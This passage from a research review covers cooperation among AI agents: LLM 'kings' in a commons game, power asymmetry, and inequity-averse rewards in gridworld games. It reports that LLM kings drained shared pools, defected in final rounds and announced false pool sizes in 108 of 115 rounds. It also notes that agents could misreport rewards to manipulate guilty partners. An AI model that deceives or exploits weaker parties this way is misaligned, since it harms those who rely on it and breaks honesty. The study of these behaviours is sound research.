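GPT-4o-mini could do the relevant arithmetic, since it picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but as king it considered only its payoff for the current round. The instructions may have contributed to the collapses. Borah's published prompts explain that the pool doubles but do not mention the $12 threshold, and this king described the $6 it left as a reasonable amount for regrowth.

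Some collapses began with the peasants. Those played by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could. The o4-mini peasants exceeded their sustainable share in every round. Weaker agents can therefore destroy a commons because they expect a powerful agent to drain it, even if that agent would have held back. Peasants played by Llama-3.3-70B tried to cooperate but did not cut their harvest enough once the pool had shrunk.

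Some kings held back. The pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run of the basic king game with GPT-4o and with Gemini 3.1 Flash. Gemini's peasants took more than their sustainable share in every round, but its king compensated by staying within its own share in 11 of 12 rounds.

GPT-4o's king, like the beam holder, showed restraint only while it was profitable. The king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12, reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month. The peasants also switched to maximising their payoff for that round. Gemini 3 Pro likewise stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games.

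In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels. The results barely changed, so the models were probably not just acting out a story about a greedy king.

#### Limits on power and false announcements

The boss and king games differ only in the $30 limit, so comparing them tests whether restricting an agent's actions can protect the others. Across the six models that Borah analysed in most detail, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. For GPT-5, it lasted 12 and 3.8 rounds. The limit made the pool last longer without any change to the model's training or goals.

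Borah imposed this limit from outside, whereas in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents sharing a fishery could write and vote on their own rules. Self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but this advantage disappeared when the fishery could not support everyone.

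When kings could announce the size of the pool, those played by the same six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. False announcements did not make the pool run out significantly sooner than in the basic king game, but the king took a larger share of what was available and payoffs became more unequal. The high rate of false figures is weak evidence that these models would lie unprompted, because the instructions told the king that its figure did not have to match the true one and asked it to explain its strategy.

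#### The original experiment with people

Borah adapted the games from an experiment with 280 students in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). The students played a single round anonymously in groups of four. In the common-pool games, adding a boss had no significant effect on the group's earnings, while adding a king lowered them significantly. The human kings had no future harvest to protect, so their behaviour is not directly comparable with that of the language models.

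Cox and colleagues also ran games with the same possible payoffs in which the students began with private money and could contribute it to a group fund. Kings took much less when the money started out private, although the other players left them similar amounts to take from. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. In their account, a king sees a contribution from private money as generous and any withdrawal from a shared pool as ungenerous, even if the final amounts are the same.

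### Why power weakens reciprocity

A king can take what the peasants leave, whether or not they want to cooperate, but in other relationships the stronger side depends on what the weaker side chooses to give. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) studies the second case with a mathematical model of evolution, in which strategies that earn more become more common.

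Two individuals play a game in rounds, and after each round they meet again with probability w. In each round, either can give up c of its own payoff to help the other. Help from the high-power individual is worth (1 + α)b to its partner, and help from the low-power individual is worth (1 − α)b, where α measures the power asymmetry and ranges from 0 for equals to almost 1. When both help, the total benefit is always 2b, so a larger α only makes the split more unequal.

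Each individual either always defects or plays tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If both play tit for tat, the high-power individual expects to earn

[(1 − α)b − c] / (1 − w).

If it defects instead, it receives (1 − α)b once and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops helping. Cooperation earns more when

w > c / [(1 − α)b].

For example, let b = 1 and c = 0.4. Between equals, cooperation is stable if the chance of another round exceeds 0.4. At α = 0.5, the chance must exceed 0.8, and at α = 0.6 or more, no chance is high enough. The low-power individual needs only a chance above 0.27 to keep cooperating at α = 0.5, because it would lose much more if its partner stopped helping.

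As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, the stronger agent stops cooperating because its weaker partner has too little to withhold in retaliation.

In this model, however, the more powerful individual gives more and receives less. At α = 0.5, it receives 0.1 a round from mutual cooperation, while its partner receives 1.1. If the powerful individual stops helping, its partner is worse off, but it was gaining very little from cooperation itself, so the breakdown is not clear evidence of exploitation.

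Colnaghi and colleagues also consider individuals who are equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker side in an unequal encounter, and who can adjust their strategy accordingly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this flexibility was almost never useful. The most successful strategy was either to play tit for tat with everyone or to defect against everyone, depending on how likely another round was.

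The snowdrift game, also called Chicken, gave a different result. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both benefit if at least one shovels. Clearing the road costs 2c in total, which they split if both shovel. With the same numbers and α = 0.5, a low-power driver who shovels alone gains 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, whereas a high-power driver who shovels alone loses 0.3. If only one is going to shovel, the weaker driver therefore has more incentive to do it.

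When the chance of another round was fairly low, the most successful strategy in this game was to play tit for tat with equals and stronger partners and to defect against weaker ones. A weaker partner playing tit for tat shovels alone only once before retaliating, which helps explain why defecting against weaker partners did well when few further rounds were likely. When the chance was higher, playing tit for tat with everyone did better. In both games, average cooperation fell as power became more unequal.

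The success of defecting against weaker partners depends on individuals switching between the stronger and weaker roles. Someone who shovels alone today may be the stronger driver in a later encounter and benefit from defecting. An agent with a permanently smaller network or a weaker set of actions never gets to be the stronger partner. When Colnaghi and colleagues fixed each individual's power, the condition for stable cooperation was the same in both games, and the stronger side was again the first to gain from defecting.

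## Inequity-averse rewards in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Inequity-averse rewards penalise unequal payoffs between agents, so they can give an agent a reason for restraint that the beam holder in the apple commons and GPT-4o's king lacked. The idea comes from experiments in which people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not in two-party bargaining. People also free-ride in voluntary cooperation games, but they sustain cooperation once they can punish free riders, even at a cost to themselves. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) showed that all these results can be explained if some people care about equity.

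### Envy and guilt as penalties

Suppose N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [αᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other players. The term with α penalises player i for earning less than others (envy), and the term with β penalises it for earning more (guilt). Dividing by N − 1 turns each sum into an average. Fehr and Schmidt argue that α is larger than β for most people, though later evidence on this is mixed.

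In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating, and there is no gap between the two. By defecting it gets 4 and its partner gets 0, so its utility is 4 − 4β. Defecting stops paying once 4 − 4β ≤ 3, that is, once β reaches 1/4. For general payoffs, Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the threshold

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

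The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting, and the denominator is the gap that its defection opens up.

Guilt makes no difference against a partner that is certain to defect. Cooperating would leave the agent 4 behind, with a utility of −4α, while defecting gives it 1. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, Hashidate's general condition for cooperating becomes, with these payoffs,

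qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ 1/4.

An agent without envy that believes its partner is 50% likely to cooperate needs a guilt weight of at least 0.5 to cooperate itself. If it also has an envy weight of 0.5, it needs a guilt weight of at least 1. Hashidate considers only guilt weights below 1, because an agent with a higher weight would prefer to throw away some of its own payoff to reduce its lead. Guilt therefore supports cooperation only when the agent has some trust in its partner, and envy raises the trust required.

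### From one move to many

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in a Markov game rewards arrive at different times. If agents compared only the current step, one that had just eaten an apple would seem to be ahead of one that ate an apple a moment earlier. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an earlier version of the paper that extended sequential social dilemmas to N players, solve this by smoothing each player's rewards over time. Demir and colleagues write the smoothed reward, or trace, of player j at step t as

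eⱼ(t) = gλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here rⱼ(t) is the reward that player j receives at that step, g is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns to maximise

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [αᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [βᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Only the comparisons use traces. The agent's own reward enters as it arrives, and every agent can observe everyone's smoothed rewards at each step.

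Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A guilt weight of 0.05 can be effective despite being far below the threshold of 1/4, because the penalty recurs at every step until the trace fades. A weight that works in a one-move game can therefore be far too strong in a long one. Suppose gλ = 0.95 and an agent eats one apple while nobody else eats anything. Its lead is 1, then 0.95, then 0.95², and so on, which adds up to 20. At β = 0.05, the guilt penalties add up to 1 before discounting, which cancels the apple's entire reward.

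### Cleaning a river and sparing an orchard

Hughes and colleagues tested these rewards in two gridworld games. Each game had five agents with the same abilities and a 15-by-15-square view, and eating an apple gave an agent a reward of 1.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and a river elsewhere on the map gradually fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody leaves the field to clean. Cleaning itself earns no reward, which makes Cleanup a public goods game.

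Harvest is a version of the apple commons in which an apple's chance of growing back at each step is 0.5 percent with one other apple nearby, 2 percent with two, and 5 percent with three or more. Cooperating means doing unrewarded work in Cleanup and leaving apples uneaten in Harvest.

In both games, agents also have a beam that reduces others' reward instead of removing them from play. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, a combined loss equal to the reward from 51 apples. A miss carries no penalty.

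To check that the games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, for example, they stopped some agents from picking apples in thinned-out patches. The resulting Schelling diagrams met the definition of a social dilemma. They then trained agents with an actor-critic method, in which one part of a network chooses actions and another estimates the expected reward. Actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely.

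Selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game. Guilt and envy had quite different effects:

| Game | Guilty agents | Envious agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, if most of the group is guilty | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five are guilty | Large improvement, even with one envious agent, but heavy losses to fines |

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into a pattern where two consistently did a lot of cleaning. According to Hughes and colleagues, guilt gives a clear signal in this game because an agent reduces its lead fastest by cleaning, which creates apples for others. Envy does not help because fining a free rider does not make cleaning any more attractive.

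Guilt is a noisier signal in Harvest, where an agent's lead depends on the exact arrangement of apples and changes quickly. Envy worked better because being behind reduced an envious agent's reward, which gave it a reason to fine whoever was taking the most. A single envious agent could deter four others from overharvesting, although it was no more capable than they were and all five had the same fining beam.

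The gain from this policing depends on the measure used. Hughes and colleagues report apples eaten separately from collective return, because fines lower the return but don't change the number of apples eaten. Envy improved both measures, but they call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient.

### An early warning of later losses

A selfish agent in Harvest would also do better if the apples lasted, so it fails partly because it hasn't learned to preserve them. It gets a reward as soon as it eats an apple, while the loss from a bare patch builds up over hundreds of steps and depends on what four other agents do. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result, known as temporal credit assignment, becomes harder as the delay grows.

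Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works as an early warning. An agent that takes too much gets ahead immediately, so guilt penalises it long before the apples run out. Envy gives the other agents a reason to fine it at about the same time. Early in training, even a modest penalty may be enough to deter defection, because agents still defect clumsily and gain little from it.

To test this, they delayed the guilt and envy penalties. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envious agents in Harvest no longer policed the others effectively. If inequity aversion worked only by changing how much each outcome was worth, the delay should have mattered much less. The result supports the argument about timing but does not show that only timing matters. A late penalty may also teach agents to avoid whatever they happen to be doing when it arrives, rather than the behavior that caused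 it.

### When one agent starts better off

Hughes and colleagues also built three small games in which two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Each game ends when all the apples are gone.

| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Left agent | Moves its uneaten apples to the right room |
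| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | Left agent | Adds apples on the right, at no cost to the left agent |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | Right agent | Removes the left agent's uneaten apples, with no gain for the right agent |

The selfish agents had no reason to press any of these buttons and did not. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in Give apples and in Dictate apples, where pressing could only lower their own reward. Envious agents pressed the button in Take apples, which destroyed the richer agent's supply.

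Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how much guilt or envy each choice requires. Suppose the left agent in Dictate apples starts with ten apples. If it eats them all, its utility is 10 − 10β. If it eats five and sends the rest across, both agents have five and its utility is 5. Sharing is better once β exceeds 1/2, twice the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because every apple it sends is one it could have eaten. Any guilt is enough in Give apples, and any envy is enough in Take apples, because the agent gives up nothing by pressing. The trained agents compared traces, so these thresholds do not apply to them exactly.

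The games were modelled on the Dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. Most people offer between 10 and 50 percent. Like them, the guilty agents gave something up for a partner that could not return the favour or retaliate.

This is the most direct evidence in the 2018 experiments about how an agent treats a worse-off partner. The left agent has a larger supply of apples rather than greater skill, but it controls what the other agent gets, as a more capable agent often would. In the earlier model of repeated cooperation between unequal partners, the stronger side stopped helping when its partner had too little to withhold. Guilt does not depend on retaliation, so it can motivate the stronger side to help where reciprocity fails.

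Take apples shows the downside of giving envy to the worse-off agent. The left agent had done nothing to the right agent, yet the pair ended up with less in total. This is not exploitation, since the right agent gained no apples for itself. The formula depends on the size of a gap and not on how it arose, so it penalises a lead gained through skill as much as one gained by harming others. It also compares raw rewards, which Demir and colleagues show can mislead when agents differ in payoffs or power.

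### Guilty agents among free riders

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents can be exploited. In Cleanup, selfish agents that never clean can still eat the apples that a cleaner's work produces. Guilt penalises an agent only for earning more than others, so an agent with guilt but no envy has no reason to fine a free rider that earns more than it does.

The Prisoner's Dilemma condition gives a rough idea of how much an agent can lose through guilt. An agent with β = 0.5 and no envy is willing to cooperate if at least half of its partners do. Suppose exactly half of them defect and the agent cannot tell which. It earns 1.5 on average by cooperating, instead of the 2.5 it would earn by defecting, and each defector it meets collects 4 instead of 1. If it could identify the defectors in advance, it would cooperate only with the others, so guilt leaves an agent most open to exploitation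 when it also lacks information about its partners.

Adding envy would make the agent more cautious, but it would also lead to fines and lost cooperation. The alternative is to give most of the group guilt, but a developer who controls only one agent cannot do that. Hughes and colleagues set the weights by hand and left open whether evolution could produce inequity-averse agents.

### Why altruism is not enough

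Another way to make agents care about each other is to add a share of the partner's payoff to the agent's own. In Hashidate's main model, an agent that earns x while its partner earns y has a utility of x + ay, where a measures its altruism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an altruist facing a cooperator gets 3 + 3a by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it cooperates if a is at least 1/3. Against a defector it gets 4a by cooperating and 1 + a by defecting, so the threshold is again 1/3. An altruist above this threshold therefore cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect, which an inequity-averse agent never does. It does so because its utility rises with its partner's payoff, including the 4 that the partner earns by exploiting it.

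In other games, altruism may fail to produce cooperation. Hashidate gives an example with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, where an agent loses more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by defecting against a cooperator. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate will cooperate if its altruism a is at least 1/3, but one that expects defection will cooperate only if a reaches 1. In a population with altruism spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, everyone may cooperate or everyone may defect, depending only on what the agents expect.

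Doubt can also undermine cooperation. Hashidate models players who distrust their own estimate of how altruistic others are and plan for a less altruistic partner. In one numerical example, a player with no doubts puts the chance that its partner is altruistic enough at 64 percent, compared with 36 percent for a player with substantial doubts. These results are theoretical and cover a single round without learning.

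In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), five learning agents played Cleanup with a reward that rose with the average outcome of the others. They collected 1,530 apples per episode, more than groups with any other reward in the comparison, but the poorest agent earned nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning.

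All five agents had the same abilities and the same benevolent reward, so neither selfishness nor a capability gap explains this split. The reward is an average, so it does not depend on who receives the apples. A cleaner's reward rises when others eat, but an eater's reward gives it no incentive to take over some of the cleaning. A reward for helping others can therefore raise the group's total while leaving one agent with all the work.

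### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both concerns into one formula. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

u = [w·(own return)^ρ + (1 − w)·(other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight w measures selfishness, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and as ρ falls, the lower return counts for more. With equal weights, returns of 9 and 1 combine to 5 at ρ = 1, 4 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.8 at ρ = −1, while two returns of 5 always combine to 5. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to future returns instead of past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned gets credit for the apples it will eat later.

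They tested it in a two-agent version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table shows averages over ten runs. Evenness of cleaning is 1 if both agents clean equally and 0 if one does all of it.

| Reward used in training | Group reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0 | 0.00 |
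| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 | 0.74 |

Wei and colleagues then varied the altruism and fairness parameters separately. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made both rewards and work very unequal. More fairness made both more equal and had little effect on the total amount of cleaning.

The combined reward also did best in Harvest, with 0.72 per step against 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. The Harvest result is weaker evidence because each method had only one random seed. Rewards were already nearly equal in that game, so there was little inequality to correct.

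The combination probably does not prevent exploitation. In both games, the best setting put only 30 percent of the weight on the agent's own return, and Wei and colleagues note that their agents tended not to punish free riders. A selfish partner could plausibly take advantage of such an agent, but they did not test this, since both agents in a pair always had the same kind of reward.

### Retests and repairs

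Mohamed and colleagues also retested the 2018 inequity-averse agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In Cleanup, agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating apples. An agent that has just eaten seems to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak penalty, which supported less cooperation.

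In Harvest the results were worse. The inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their average collective return was −1,935, as much as the group would lose from 38 hits with no apples collected. In 2018, envious agents had raised the collective return in this game despite the fines. The retest used seven agents instead of five, a different map that agents could see in full, and a different learning method. It shows that the original success was sensitive to the set-up, but not which of these changes was responsible.

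Their repair has each agent estimate the others' rewards. The agent learns to predict its own rewards and applies that prediction to what it sees others do, so it needs no access to their actual rewards. It also adds the future reward it would expect in the other agent's position. A cleaner no longer seems poor, because the estimate includes the apples that will soon grow.

With this fix, each of the five agents in Cleanup ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group collected about 12 percent less than the benevolent agents, but the poorest agent earned more than twice as much as under inequity aversion with true rewards. The look-ahead probably accounts for most of the improvement, since Mohamed and colleagues found that the method did not work well without it.

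The look-ahead failed when agents could see only a window of 15 by 15 squares, the same size as in the original experiments. Each agent then judged another's prospects from a small part of the map and reacted to gaps that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. The look-ahead therefore depends on agents having a good view of each other's circumstances.

Choosing the weights also remains difficult. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the guilt weight from human data instead of setting it by hand. In the experiment they used, people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery that also affected a partner. They estimated how much unhappier participants were after a partner's bad result when the participants had made the choice themselves. Agents trained with the resulting weight of 1.118 chose the safe option 46 percent of the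 time, close to the human rate of 48 percent. However, the standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all, and the match may be luck.

None of these changes lets an agent stop cooperating with a free rider. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem for two players. The agent estimates the long-term reward of each pair of actions and predicts how its partner will respond. It then swaps the players' roles in its own estimates to judge how good the outcome would be for the partner. Depending on how the partner behaves, the agent switches between a policy that adds this value to its own and one that subtracts it, much as in tit for tat.

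Morri and colleagues report that a single agent of this kind could induce cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected. They tested it in repeated matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a simplified Cleanup. The method does not need access to the partner's rewards, and the two players' payoffs can differ in size as long as their order is the same. But swapping roles requires both players to have the same actions available. If a weaker partner could not clean, the agent's estimates of that partner's position would be wrong, and the agent might retaliate against it for not cleaning.

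## Inequity-averse rewards when agents differ in payoff or power

Inequity aversion treats a reward gap as a sign that some agent is taking too much, which makes sense only if agents that behave alike earn similar rewards. Demir and colleagues removed this condition by giving agents in two social dilemmas unequal payoffs or unequal powers. They then trained the agents with inequity aversion and with a related method, social value orientation. Both methods sometimes gave agents an incentive to attack cooperating partners.

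### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent share a grid where coins of both colours appear one at a time. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent cooperates by collecting only coins of its own colour. This version of Harvest has ten agents, and the beam removes its target for 25 steps, as in the apple commons, instead of imposing a fine. An agent cooperates by leaving apples unpicked in patches where few remain and by not firing at other cooperators.

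Each of the four variants contains two types of agent:

| Variant | Disadvantaged type | Advantaged type |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | 0.5 per coin; loses 1 per stolen coin | 1.5 per coin; loses 3 per stolen coin |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | 0.5 per apple | 1.5 per apple |
| Coins, unequal effects | Standard agent | After it steals a coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps |
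| Harvest, unequal beams | Standard beam | Wider beam |

The wider beam and the effect on coins matter only when an agent defects. When Demir and colleagues prevented defection in those two variants, the asymmetry disappeared.

Because rewards in Coins are unequal, the group's total return cannot show whether the richer agent is stealing coins from the poorer one. When it steals a coin, the richer agent gains 1.5 and the poorer agent loses 1, so the pair gains 0.5, the same as when the poorer agent picks up the coin itself. Demir and colleagues' separate results for each type are therefore essential for detecting this exploitation.

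The baseline is independent Q-learning with deep Q-networks, as in Gathering. The measures are average return, the share of coins that agents collect in their own colour and, in Harvest, sustainability, peace and the number of agents that each agent hits. In Coins with unequal rewards, the baseline agents took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero because gains and losses cancelled. Out of two red and two blue coins, each agent gets one of each colour. The richer agent gains 3 from its two coins and loses 3 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour, while the poorer agent gains 1 and loses 1.

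### How equality of reward misfires

Suppose two agents cooperate fully for one step and each picks an apple, worth 1.5 to one and 0.5 to the other. With the envy weight of 5 that worked best in 2018, the poorer agent's training reward is

0.5 − 5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −4.5.

Cooperating better will not help the poorer agent, because it has to pick three times as many apples as its partner to earn as much. If it stops its partner from earning anything, even by giving up its own apple, its training reward rises to 0. The richer agent has a guilt weight of only 0.05, so its training reward is 1.45 and it has little reason to hold back.

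Social value orientation compares rewards by their ratio instead of their difference. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it from social psychology. If agent i earns rᵢ and the others earn r̄ on average, its reward angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ),

and it learns to maximise

U = rᵢ − w|θ* − θ|.

θ* is the target angle and w sets the strength of the penalty. A target of 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 90° means the others get it all, and 45° means the agent earns the same as the others' average. As with inequity aversion, the comparison uses rewards smoothed over time.

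Demir and colleagues set the target to 45° for every agent. In the apple example, the poorer agent's angle is about 72° and the richer agent's about 18°, so both are 27° off target and receive the same penalty. The poorer agent can remove its penalty by cutting its partner's reward to 0.5. A developer who knew the payoff ratio could instead set the targets to 72° and 18°, and neither agent would then be penalized for equal harvests.

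Equality can also undermine cooperation when the reward has no social term. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025) examines how to distribute endowments among individuals who may meet again. When all are equally productive, equal endowments support full cooperation over the widest range of probabilities of another round. When productivity differs, some unequal endowments support full cooperation where equal ones fail.

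### What the unequal agents did

In Harvest with unequal rewards, inequity aversion made the poorer agents stop moving, and the richer ones collected the remaining apples. The size of the penalty helps explain why they stopped. Demir and colleagues used an envy weight of 3 in Harvest and smoothing that makes each reward count about nine times over. If all ten agents picked apples at the same steady rate, a poorer agent's envy penalty would be about 30 times its income from apples.

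Standing still was probably not a best response, however, since every apple an agent eats also narrows the gap. A more likely cause is that the penalty depended mostly on five richer agents and masked the effect of the poorer agent's own actions. The unequal payoffs do seem to have caused the breakdown, because inequity aversion had outperformed the baseline when all agents were equal.

Social value orientation led to higher returns and more peace than inequity aversion in this variant, but the richer agents spent more time out of play than the poorer ones. Both types hit others equally often, so Demir and colleagues conclude that the poorer agents were aiming at the richer ones. That conclusion fits the incentive in the formula, but the measures do not record who hit whom, and richer agents firing mainly at each other would produce the same pattern.

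The poorer agents were also more aggressive under the baseline. This is surprising because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a constant does not change its best response. The unequal payoffs must instead have changed how the agents learned, perhaps because smaller rewards gave the networks a weaker signal.

When the agents had unequal beams, inequity aversion improved returns, peace and sustainability over the baseline but widened the gap between the two types of agent.

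In Coins, the agent that could control which coins appeared earned less than its standard partner under the baseline. After each theft, only coins of this agent's colour appeared for 25 steps, and its partner took many of them, reducing the agent's reward by 2 each time. An extra power is therefore not always an advantage once the other agent has adapted to it.

### Three repairs

#### Scaling rewards to each agent's range

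Demir and colleagues first changed what the agents compare. The system records the highest and lowest smoothed reward that each agent has had so far. It then replaces the smoothed reward e with

(e − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

which runs from 0 to 1. The social term uses this scaled value, while the agent's own reward stays as it is. If 1.5 and 0.5 are the best that the two apple pickers can do and 0 is the worst, both score 1 and neither pays a penalty.

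The earlier example of a prisoner whose prior conviction adds five years to every sentence shows what scaling can and cannot do. The table lists this prisoner's training reward when the other prisoner cooperates, with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05.

| Choice | Own reward (minus years served) | Training reward, raw comparison | Training reward, scaled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
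| Cooperate | −6 | −31 | −6 |
| Defect | −5 | −15 | −5.05 |

Under the raw comparison, defection gains the prisoner 16 points instead of 1. Scaling removes this false incentive, but defection still gives the prisoner 0.95 more than cooperation. Guilt would need a weight of at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice.

Scaling also fixes a flaw in the reward angle. Without it, an agent that gains 1 while its partner loses 2 has the same angle, −63°, as an agent that loses 1 while its partner gains 2. Scaled values are never negative, so these opposite cases get different angles.

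#### Heavier weights for some agents

The second repair multiplies each agent's social weights by a number that the developer chooses. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with greater advantages or more influence on the environment should meet a stricter standard, much as people with higher incomes pay more under progressive taxation. The multipliers, from Demir and colleagues, are:

| Variant | Inequity aversion: disadvantaged / advantaged | Social value orientation: disadvantaged / advantaged |
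|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | 4 / 12 | 2 / 6 |
| Coins, unequal effects | 13.5 / 8 | 4.5 / 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | 4 / 6 | 1 / 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal beams | 4 / 6 | 1 / 1.5 |

#### Local estimates of others' rewards

Both original methods need every agent's reward at every step. In the repaired versions, each agent keeps a list of estimates with the time of each one, and updates it in three stages:

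1. For each agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see.
2. It updates and rescales its own smoothed reward.
3. For each agent in view, it takes that agent's current scaled value directly.

If agent A sees B, and B last saw C ten steps ago, A adopts B's ten-step-old value for C. In Harvest, where agents see only an 11-by-11-square window, the average age of these estimates quickly fell to a low level during training.

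This removes the need for a central source of information, but the agents still have to share their values truthfully. Demir and colleagues' agents could not lie, but an agent that falsely reported doing badly could make guilty partners hold back and could avoid the envy of others.

#### Results of the combined repairs

With all three changes, inequity-averse agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the poorer agents became active again and firing decreased. The difference in peace between the two types under social value orientation also disappeared. With unequal beams, the two types earned similar returns and peace rose. Cooperation also emerged faster in Coins when one agent could affect which coins appeared.

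The evidence supports the combined repairs but shows little about what each one contributes. Demir and colleagues never tested the repairs one at a time, so scaling, heavier weights or both could account for the gains. They also compared local estimates only with the original methods, not with a scaled and reweighted version that had full information.

### Who sets the weights

A developer sets the multipliers by hand for each game, and the choices do not consistently follow the stated principle. In Coins with unequal effects, the agent with the extra power has the smaller weight under both methods. In Coins with unequal rewards, the richer agent has three times the weight of the poorer one. Yet the poorer agent has more influence if influence is measured by the harm each can do, because its thefts lower its partner's reward by 3, while the richer agent's thefts lower its partner's by 1.

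The multiplier strengthens envy as well as guilt. For the agents with wider beams in Harvest, it raises the guilt weight from 0.05 to 0.3 and the envy weight from 3 to 18. The agents best able to attack others therefore have the strongest reason to do so when they fall behind. Peace still improved in these experiments, but multiplying only the guilt weight would better match the idea of greater responsibility.

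Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the weights during training. But an agent that adjusts its own weight to maximise its own reward would have a strong incentive to set that weight to zero. Someone would still have to choose the goal the weights are trained to achieve.

### What scaling can hide

The argument for scaling refers to the best and worst outcomes an agent could have, but the formula uses the best and worst it has had so far. The two ranges can be very different for an agent that others keep away from the resource.

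Suppose two agents have the same abilities and payoffs, but one has driven the other out of a rich territory. Its smoothed reward ranges from 0 to 10, while the excluded agent's ranges from 0 to 1. If their current rewards are 8 and 0.8, dividing each by its own maximum gives 0.8 for both, so neither the guilt nor the envy penalty applies despite the tenfold gap. Scaling can therefore leave a large and lasting gap unpenalized, even when exploitation created it.

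It is also unclear whether the agents' rewards are comparable. In the two variants with unequal rewards, each type faces the standard game with every payoff multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5. If the multipliers only change the units, equal numbers of apples are a fair result. But if the rewards represent something like income, the poorer agents earn a third as much for the same work. Scaling then removes the inequality that progressive taxation is meant to address, and the hand-set weights have to reintroduce it.

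Mohamed and colleagues also tested their method of estimating others' rewards in a version of Cleanup where two of the five agents received a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. An agent using this method values everyone's apples at its own reward per apple, so a partner's higher payoff per apple causes no envy. Unlike with scaling, the agent can still tell when a partner gets far fewer apples.

Under inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 224 with these estimates and 117 with true rewards. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others under every method, so they earned about twice as much. Even agents that could see the true rewards did not offset this difference. However, Mohamed and colleagues had tuned the methods for equal payoffs, which led them to choose a weak guilt penalty for agents with true rewards.

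### Fairness without comparing agents directly

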